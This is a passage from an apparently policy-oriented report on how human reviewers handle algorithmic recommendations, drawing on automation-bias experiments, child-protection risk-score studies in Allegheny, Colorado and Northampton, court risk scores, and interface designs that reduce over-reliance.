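That is true of this task, but it's hard to see how anyone could have succeeded, because participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm. A recommendation in the worst group was at least 26 percentiles off, probably because the student had done much better or worse than her profile suggested, and nothing on the screen would have shown this. A benefits reviewer who checks a false earnings figure against itself has the same problem. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to improve a prediction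 by thinking harder about the same facts, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who can telephone an employer.

Participants also adjusted the algorithm's recommendations about 0.9 percentiles less than the human ones when they made a change. The researchers interpreted this as automation bias, though if so, the bias was small.

### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) used a task in which people could check the advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under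 and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier trials, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates seem low partly because the researchers appear to have divided by all easier trials with AI advice, although half of that advice was right. Their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what this method would give. When they analysed only trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 18% and 8%.

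Even these figures include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the advice, and so had no reason to switch. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and the cadets got 77%. If each group was as accurate in the test as in practice, then when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the public switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time and the cadets about 10%. These are rough estimates, but they measure harmful switching, which the published 9.0% and 3.9% do not.

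The researchers also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because only half of the trials had correct advice, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice. The figure apparently includes people who already agreed with the advice and so didn't change their answer.

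The cadets clearly followed wrong advice less often, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI helped. But the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, and they took the test three years later, when far more people had used AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and for participants' knowledge and experience of AI. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made mistakes, however, which suggests that a course about AI would not be enough.

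Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public made no such distinction. In the experiment, the source was wrong just as often under either description. In an office, relying more on a source described as extensively tested would be sensible, provided that the description is true.

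Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI system than for a human analyst. Together with the Dutch studies, this suggests that an agency should worry more about whether its reviewers can recognise bad advice, from a person or a computer, than about whether they defer too readily to computers.

### What more than a hundred experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision, as a benefits reviewer does.

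The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average performance of the combination − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

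The averages include cases with opposite results. Combining people with the AI improved on both when people did better alone (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI did better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues studied using the same setup.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
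| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no basis for overruling a system that can. The hypothesis fits the cadets, who were better at the task and less easily misled.

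Before launching a system, an agency can apply this finding by asking reviewers to decide a set of closed cases without the system, running the system on the same cases, and comparing both with the right answers. If reviewers do better, perhaps because they can call employers, review has a good chance of improving results. If the system does better, general review will probably make results worse, and the agency might limit reviewers to questions that they answer better than the system. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and the system in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but they are too few to rule out chance.

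Where the law requires a human to decide, the agency can't use the system alone, so it is less useful to compare officials using the system with whichever of the two does better alone. The agency needs to know whether officials do better with the system than without it. Most experiments also count all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very harmful mistakes, even if average accuracy falls.

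Explanations and confidence scores, which suppliers often promote as aids to oversight, made no significant difference on average. A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers a possible reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so they could not learn when to trust the system. Explanations were associated with better combined results in experiments that gave such feedback and worse ones in those that did not. The two groups of experiments may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call for direct tests.

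The researchers conclude from their results that the literature is too pessimistic about how well people work with AI. The pessimistic results may be more relevant to a benefits office, because its officials seldom learn whether a refusal was right.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, examined over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite it for the finding that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. They add that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

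### From an experiment to an office

An experiment with a realistic error rate requires many reviews. If 3% of flags are wrong, participants must review about 3,300 flagged files to see 100 wrong flags, compared with 200 files if half are wrong. The advice given to the cadets was wrong half the time, and in the Dutch studies every score conflicted with the written evaluation.

Frequent errors, like planted cases, can make people more alert. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. How well an experiment reflects an office's work therefore depends on how often reviewers there meet errors. Where only a quarter of fraud flags are right, reviewers see wrong flags all day, much as participants do. But a social worker who handles unflagged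 referrals may see hundreds before one contains a problem that the system missed, so an experiment with frequent system errors will probably overstate her chances of noticing it.

The experiments are also too short for habits to form. The typical cadet spent 12 minutes on the survey, and the Dutch participants made a single decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare because people there have long relied on dependable automation. They also suggest that officials could become more deferential as they gain experience with accurate systems. To check this, an agency could spread the test files over several weeks and compare reviewers' reliance in the first and last weeks.

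None of these participants had claimants waiting, so they could give each case as much attention as the task allowed, although the cadets' task had a time limit. An agency can reproduce some of the pressure of real work by giving reviewers their usual number of files and their usual deadline. It is harder to reproduce the influence of a manager who frowns on overrides or a colleague who says the system is always right. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation can, through its standing procedures, instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment that tests people separately would miss this error because it starts with the organisation. Testing people alone can also make them look worse than they are, since a real reviewer may ask someone more experienced about an odd case.

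People who know researchers are watching may try to appear careful or fair. This could explain part of the civil servants' leniency towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, even though the researchers had promised them anonymity. By contrast, some participants in paid online panels hardly read the task, so the Dutch researchers excluded citizens who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes.

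Because of these differences, an agency can't assume that if 10% of participants in an experiment abandon a correct answer, 10% of its own reviewers will too. Comparisons between randomly chosen groups are more likely to hold in its office. If reviewers in an experiment catch more wrong flags when they see the employer's letter first, the agency has reason to use that order, though it should confirm the result in live work.

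A bad result is also more informative than a good one. Suppose the agency's own reviewers, with plenty of time, frequent errors and the contradicting letter in the file, catch only 60% of wrong flags. They are unlikely to reach 95% with a full caseload, so the agency should change the design or drop the plan. If they catch 97%, the agency has learned only that they can catch wrong flags under good conditions. It could then run a second round with a normal workload and wrong flags at the rate it expects in practice, though the result would be less precise. It could also keep a second official checking every refusal until planted cases confirm the result.

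## Evidence from public services that use the tools

Officials' decisions in a live service are better evidence of how reviewers behave than experiments are, because participants in an experiment know that a wrong answer will hurt nobody. But these decisions are also harder to interpret. When a child-protection team makes a good decision with a risk score on the screen, the score may have helped or the team may have ignored it.

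Much of the field evidence comes from American child protection. When someone reports a concern about a child, staff decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. Several counties have given these staff a score, calculated from past records, that predicts whether the child will end up in foster care. Some of these counties have let researchers study the results.

### Ways to learn from a live service

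The most reliable way to test a tool is to show its output for some randomly chosen cases, hide it for the rest, and compare what happens to the people concerned. The agency has to decide what to randomise. A trial in Douglas County, Colorado, randomised by team and day, so each new report about a family gave it another chance of having its score shown. That blurs the difference between the groups. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem in another Colorado county by randomising each household only once.

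Sometimes an accident can stand in for the draw. In a large county in the western United States, the case management system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Their method, called difference-in-differences, works roughly like this:

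effect of the score = change in morning decisions after launch − change in afternoon decisions over the same period

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both meetings, such as a new state policy, but not of anything that affected only one, such as a change in which staff worked mornings. When teams had the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families and used a less intrusive procedure for more of those they investigated. They treated higher-risk families much as before. The effects were small and faded over time, so a study of the first few months alone would have overstated them.

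An agency that shows a tool's output to everyone from the start can only compare its records before and after launch. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes such an evaluation, which looked for a break in existing trends when the county introduced the tool. The county acknowledged that this method is less robust than a randomised trial.

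Researchers can also watch staff at work. Recordings of meetings capture the reasons staff give for following or rejecting a score, which a table of decisions leaves out, though these may not be the reasons they acted on.

All these methods can show how a tool changes decisions. To find out whether reviewers catch its errors, researchers also need cases where they know the output was wrong. Researchers could not ethically show call workers false scores about real children, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused workers there to see such scores.

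### The fault in Allegheny County

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send a report for investigation or close it. They know what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items about the family in public records. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used those records, but not the call, to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

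The tool used two models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that any child in the family received from either model. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool also flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still close it if a supervisor approved.

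Some time after launch, the county discovered that the tool had been using wrong inputs. When the tool looked up a family's records in real time, the database sometimes returned a zero instead of the correct number or a "yes". A parent with several earlier child-welfare cases might have appeared to have none. Other inputs changed for ordinary reasons, such as staff later identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser.

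De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used recalculated inputs to work out the score each worker should have seen and compared it with the score shown on screen. The two were usually the same or close. The recalculated score shows only what the tool would have produced without the fault. It may still be wrong about the child, because even a properly working model is inaccurate for some families.

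The researchers studied decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice in those cases.

| What the screen showed | What a correct calculation gave | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag or no flag | 66% |
| Flag | No flag | 57% |
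| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | around 30% |

Workers investigated families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores, so they were not simply following the score on the screen. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in that group, compared with 15% of the others they visited, which suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile.

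The difference for wrong flags is much less certain. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller analysis by the same three researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), reports only 41 wrongly flagged cases. If the 57% comes from about that many, the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 71%, a range that includes the 66% for all flagged cases.

### What supervisor approval changed

The fuller analysis compared similar reports, taking account of the worker, the month and the type of allegation. When the tool wrongly displayed a flag, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as without one (p = 0.02). Investigations that followed a wrong flag also led to services or a reopened case less often than other comparable investigations. Both results suggest that the flag led workers to investigate some families needlessly, which is a commission error. The researchers had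 set a strict threshold of p = 0.01, so they describe this evidence as a hint rather than a finding. The effect on investigations would be significant at the commonly used threshold of 0.05.

The approval rule is a plausible cause, because a worker who agreed with the flag could act alone, while one who disagreed had to persuade someone else. The study cannot separate the effect of this burden from that of the high score shown with the flag, because every worker who saw such a flag was also subject to the rule. The rule did not stop all overrides, since workers and supervisors closed about a third of the flagged cases.

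Missing flags did far less harm. Workers investigated 65% of the cases that deserved a flag before launch and 77% after it, and the later rate was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. Most of the families whose flag the fault had hidden still had a fairly high score on the screen, which may explain why the rate rose for them too. The researchers also suggest that the tool's arrival led workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

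### Whether the workers noticed the errors

These results show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but not that they could recognise a wrong score. A worker who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the records would also have investigated many families whose scores were too low. Even before the tool existed, workers more often investigated families that it would have given a high score.

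The fault also wasn't random, because the researchers could partly predict its size from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low received services more often than families with the same score, correctly calculated. They may therefore have been at greater risk in ways that the caller described, and workers could have been responding to those descriptions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. The workers apparently still protected many children from the fault, but an agency that relied on its workers to report a broken database could have waited a long time.

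Experience may also have helped, since many of the workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool arrived. Still, those who handled at least 500 reports both before and after launch made decisions closer to the scores once they had the tool. The researchers leave open whether people hired after launch, who have never worked without a score, would be as good at resisting a wrong one. An agency could find out by comparing how often the two groups catch errors in planted cases.

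The workers' judgement also affected racial differences in investigation rates. If the tool had made the decisions alone, 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of others would have been investigated, a gap of 15 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points, the same as before launch. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied the same tool's adoption. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, a 2023 version of that paper found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations and removals. So the two teams agree that the gap did not widen after launch, but not on whether it narrowed.

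All this concerns the tool's first version. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) records that a new version that used different data and a different display replaced it in December 2018. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

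### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and agreed which families to investigate, about 30% of them. The trial covered 4,681 children. For roughly half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they had access.

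The researchers then searched statewide hospital records for signs of harm. This is a strong outcome measure because the agency's decisions do not determine who goes to a hospital with a broken arm.

| Hospital visits per child | Without access | Change with access | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
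| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For injuries, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injuries. The current version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, after notes of the discussions confirmed that the teams in those meetings had not used the tool.

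When the researchers combined the six outcomes into one index, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the way of combining them. A simpler count of separate visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). The largest effect, a 60% drop in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, comes from a comparison they had not registered. The results make a benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain. A second trial with the same outcomes would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

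The teams investigated no more families than before and no more of the families with high scores, so the improvement did not come from following the score. It seems to have come from choosing better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to slightly less harm later, though that difference could be chance.

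Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the caller had just reported. Teams with access to the score mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes a little more often in their discussion notes. The benefit was mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded doubt. But the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded people to think about family history.

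They also asked whether the algorithm alone would have done better. The law did not allow them to test this, so they estimated it using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For plausible effects of an investigation, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison therefore does not fully support the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence on fairness is firmer, because estimating which children the algorithm would have chosen takes fewer assumptions. The algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did.

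The study is not wholly independent of the tool's makers. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments, and she helps lead the research programme that includes the trial. She also co-wrote the Haim and Rittenhouse studies. The registration and the outside hospital records offer some protection against bias.

### The Northampton County trial

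*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, the researchers randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records.

In this case, decisions did follow the score. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

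The fall in reports is encouraging, but it is less direct evidence that children are safer than a fall in injuries would be. A child in foster care no longer lives with the people whom neighbours or teachers might have reported, so reports could fall even if some of the placements were unnecessary. Judging whether the extra placements were good for the children would require evidence on their health or schooling over several years. The trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate change in racial disparities, especially among the few children with the highest scores.

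The two trials are similar in size and both report benefits, but the staff used the scores differently. A high score did not make an investigation more likely in Colorado, while in Northampton it led to more services and more removals. An agency can't infer from either result how its own staff would respond.

### How teams talk about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from the Douglas County trial, not from the one by Grimon and Mills. The two counties used similar tools from the same research centre. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to a score and some without. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new allegation and reached a provisional decision before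 looking at any score.

When the score matched the team's view, the team accepted it and moved on, and the researchers heard no one question it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people, because they had to say yes or no and a 12 did not favor either answer. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered foster care, but no one discussed it.

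When the score differed from their own judgment, the teams looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old reports and to alcohol, and did not take the present allegation into account. Some of these objections were sound, since a child with an untroubled history and a fresh injury could get a 1 because the tool did not use the new report. Other objections were guesses. Staff assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Several admitted that they had not read the training material or did not know what went into the score.

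Only two decisions changed because of a score. One team had closed a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered the child's unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. Another had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but alerted the colleagues handling that case after seeing a score of 20. Both teams became more cautious. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between scores and decisions.

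The teams questioned the tool only when it contradicted their own judgment, and people who do that will reject right scores along with wrong ones. Their questioning is therefore not clear evidence of healthy independence. The transcripts don't record which decisions were correct, so they can't show how often the teams rejected right scores. They also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little reason to trust it.

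When teams saw the score may explain part of the contrast with Grimon and Mills. In that study, teams looked at the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after it had already reached a decision.

### Evidence from the courts

The results from American courts are less encouraging. Many judges use a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing when they decide whether to release the person before trial. Supporters expected these scores to reduce the number of people in jail sharply. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that studies found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores.

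A 2019 study by Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after judges began receiving risk scores, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely than judges elsewhere, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny, by contrast, human discretion left a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone.

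Fogliato and colleagues describe another accidental experiment, in Maryland, where human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Bushway and colleagues found in 2012 that judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. The pattern in Allegheny was closer to the reverse: workers resisted scores that were too low and may have followed flags that were wrong. The direction of an error evidently matters, and averaging over both directions would hide this. Call workers may fear missing an abused child more than making a needless visit, and judges may have different fears.

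### Why the results differ

Independent information probably explains the most. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could open the records, so they could still see a family's history when the tool's input contained a zero. In Colorado, the agency deliberately limited the tool to past records and left out the present allegation, so staff always had information that the score did not include. HMRC's temporary reviewers and the students who adjusted predictions of maths results had no such advantage. A newer tool that also uses the allegation may predict better, but its reviewers will have less independent evidence for catching its mistakes.

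Reviewers also need time to use what they know. Douglas County's teams had 12 minutes on average and could take up to 40 minutes on a difficult report. Grimon and Mills found the greatest benefit in discussions of at least 15 minutes. This doesn't prove that longer meetings make a score more useful, because complicated cases take longer and leave more room for improvement. To test this, an agency would have to vary the time allowed for similar cases.

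Staff with formal authority to override a tool may be unable to use that authority in practice. In the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides, an adviser could learn something from a jobseeker that the algorithm had not taken into account and still be unable to act on it. The teams in Colorado faced no penalty for ignoring the score, and the tool did not require any particular action, but one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". Deciding as a group may make it easier to disagree with a score. Larger teams in the Colorado trial reduced some disparities more than smaller ones, but Grimon and Mills did not assign people to teams at random.

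The last difference is whether the tool informs a judgement or sets a default. In Allegheny, low and middling scores only informed workers' judgement, and workers readily departed from them. A flag set a default, and the researchers found signs of automation bias in flagged cases. A default can still be worthwhile if staff often close serious cases by mistake, because making them consult a supervisor may do more good for children than harm to families. Grimon and Mills looked for evidence of such mistakes among children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate. These children later suffered harm 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above it when they could. A rule forcing teams to investigate would therefore have prevented little further harm once they could see the score.

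### Whether the tool helped and whether reviewers caught its errors

A service can improve after it adopts a tool even if its reviewers are bad at catching the tool's mistakes. In this illustration, the tool is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 150. The table shows how many decisions the reviewers get right.

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (850 cases) | 600 | 720 |
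| Tool wrong (150 cases) | 100 | 40 |
| All cases | 700 | 760 |

Reviewers make 60 more correct decisions when they see the tool's output, so a randomised trial would correctly find that the tool helped. Yet they follow 110 of the 150 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 73%. In 60 of those 110 cases, they would have decided correctly without the tool. Some people are therefore harmed who would not have been harmed without it, which matters if they have something in common, such as a foreign surname or an unusual family.

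An agency can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Reviewers who ignored the tool completely would decide 100 of the 150 cases correctly, and an agency that looked only at wrong outputs might credit them with catching two thirds of the errors. They would have caught none, because they never considered the tool's output, and the money spent on the tool would have been wasted.

The Colorado and Northampton trials measured the overall effect, but not how often staff followed a wrong score, because nobody knew which scores were wrong. The Allegheny studies examined wrong scores but had no comparison group of workers who handled the same kinds of cases at the same time without seeing those scores. The researchers wanted to use reports from before launch for that comparison, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out which wrong scores it would have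 produced for those reports.

An agency can prepare for both questions with little extra work by adding each case's inputs to its log of outputs and system versions, and by hiding the output from reviewers in a random share of cases where the law and safety allow. When it later discovers a fault or audits a sample, it will know which outputs were wrong and which reviewers saw them. In the illustration, if the agency hid half the outputs, reviewers would see about 75 of the wrong ones and not see the other 75. They would decide correctly in about 50 of the 75 cases where the output was hidden and about 20 of the 75 where it was shown, a difference far too large to be chance. With only 41 wrong flags in total, as in Allegheny, the agency could detect an effect of that size but would probably miss an effect half as large.

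## Reducing over-reliance

Reviewers may follow a wrong flag because nothing in the file contradicts it, or because they have 10 minutes for work that takes 45. A confirmation pop-up would not help in either case. An office should therefore first make sure reviewers have the information and time they need, and only then change the screen and train its staff. If too many errors remain, it can add a second reviewer.

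### Evidence, time and authority

The office can list its most common flags and write beside each one a document or phone call that could prove it wrong. For a gap between declared and recorded earnings, that might be a call to the employer. If nobody can think of such a check, reviewers can't catch a wrong flag, and the office should spend the review money on correcting the data instead. HMRC had an employment check but postponed it until after families had lost their payments.

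In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people read a language model's answer and then did their own research online. They moved less far towards the answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so people with access to other sources can tell the two apart to some extent. (The wrong answers may also have been less convincing to begin with.)

Checking takes time, which the office has to pay for. In this illustration, the system raises 6,500 flags a year and a proper review takes 45 minutes:

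6,500 × 45 ÷ 60 = 4,875 hours.

If a full-time official has about 1,600 hours a year for casework, the office needs roughly three reviewers. At ten minutes per flag, the work would take about 1,080 hours, and one reviewer could do it. But ten minutes is not enough time to call an employer, wait for a payslip and read it, so the office would save two salaries by giving up most of the checking.

Raising the threshold for a flag also gives reviewers more time for each case. In the earlier illustration, the higher threshold reduced the number of flags from 6,500 to 3,160, so one and a half reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each instead of 22. The system would miss 400 more wrong claims, though hurried reviewers might have approved some of them anyway.

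Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. A manager can test this by tracing the last 20 overrides to see whether each payment went out, how long it took, and whether anyone made the reviewer justify the override. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that officials have good reason to defer to the system where managers reward speed. This is plausible, but his article is a commentary and does not test different workloads.

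### Equal work for agreeing and disagreeing

Software often makes it easier to accept an output than to change it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But extra effort does not always make people defer. In Allegheny County, where overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were still less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

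If rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, an office can remove the extra work or require the same work for both decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the second option in *Think Before You Accept*, with 129 students at an American university. Each student drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model. Four of these were deliberately bad, including one that cited invented references. About half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to justify every decision in writing.

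| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Good suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The requirement made students more selective, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted two in five of the bad suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found that many of the reasons they gave were superficial. An office could instead ask for one specific piece of evidence from outside the claim data, such as "Employer confirmed by phone that the job ended on 28 April." If this takes two minutes per flag, it adds about 217 hours a year, less than a seventh of a full-time post.

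Supervisors should then read a sample of the reasons for both acceptances and overrides. They should ask how the reviewer reached her decision, even when the decision was right. If they investigate only overrides that go wrong, agreeing with the system becomes the safe choice for reviewers.

Too much emphasis on independence can lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often because of concern about their image, even though they knew the recommendations were 85% accurate. The answers they preferred were right only about 25% of the time. Reviewers might make the same mistake if a manager praised them for disagreeing with the system.

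Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't decide yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people suspended judgement much less often when they had AI advice. Offering money for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to suspend judgement, but did not cancel the effect of the advice. Reviewers would therefore probably not use a "more evidence needed" button unless managers treated that choice as a normal outcome and allowed time to get the evidence.

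### Judging before seeing the output

DWP hides the Advances Model's score from the staff who decide on payments, so they can't defer to it. They also can't learn from it, which would be a loss if the score is useful, as the score in the Colorado trial seems to have been. An office can instead show the output later or only on request.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 online participants to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after choosing an ingredient themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

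The table shows what happened when the advice was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong advice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or ask | 48% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse than people without any advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so an office can choose between them on practical grounds. A 30-second wait adds only about 54 hours of work a year for 6,500 flags, but a tired reviewer may not use it to think about the case. If the reviewer instead records a decision before seeing the output, the office can see how the output changes her judgement.

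Asking reviewers to assess a file before they see the system's output works only if they also receive unflagged files. It is poorly suited to a language model that summarises case files, because a reviewer who has already read the whole file has no use for the summary.

### Confidence scores and explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that make people consider the evidence for themselves from those that give them more information about the system. The second group includes confidence scores and explanations, which suppliers can add without changing anyone's job.

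*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, compared AI help with and without explanations. Online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the recommendation.

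Adding explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than showing confidence scores alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% with an explanation added. The averages were close because people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The same happened on the law questions, where a person had written the explanations, so even a well-written explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

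The confidence scores were more useful because they indicated which recommendations to check most carefully. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence included seven of the eight wrong ones. An office with similar scores could allow more time for low-confidence flags and less for the rest. It should first check that the scores are accurate, since the researchers had to correct theirs before using them. It should also set one rule for how all officials use the scores, because two officials with different cut-offs for trusting the AI would treat the same claimant differently. Some participants trusted the AI only above a personal cut-off, usually between 80% and 100% but sometimes as low as 65%.

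A confidence score does not protect against false data. If a tax record wrongly shows that a claimant earns £1,400 a month, the system may assign high confidence to a mistaken flag.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's output against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of just agreeing. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much less work.

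In one set of experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI that recommended an exit and highlighted the path to it. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which took a long time to solve unaided. People relied more on wrong advice when the AI gave written directions ("left, left, up"), which were harder to follow than a highlighted path. In a further experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

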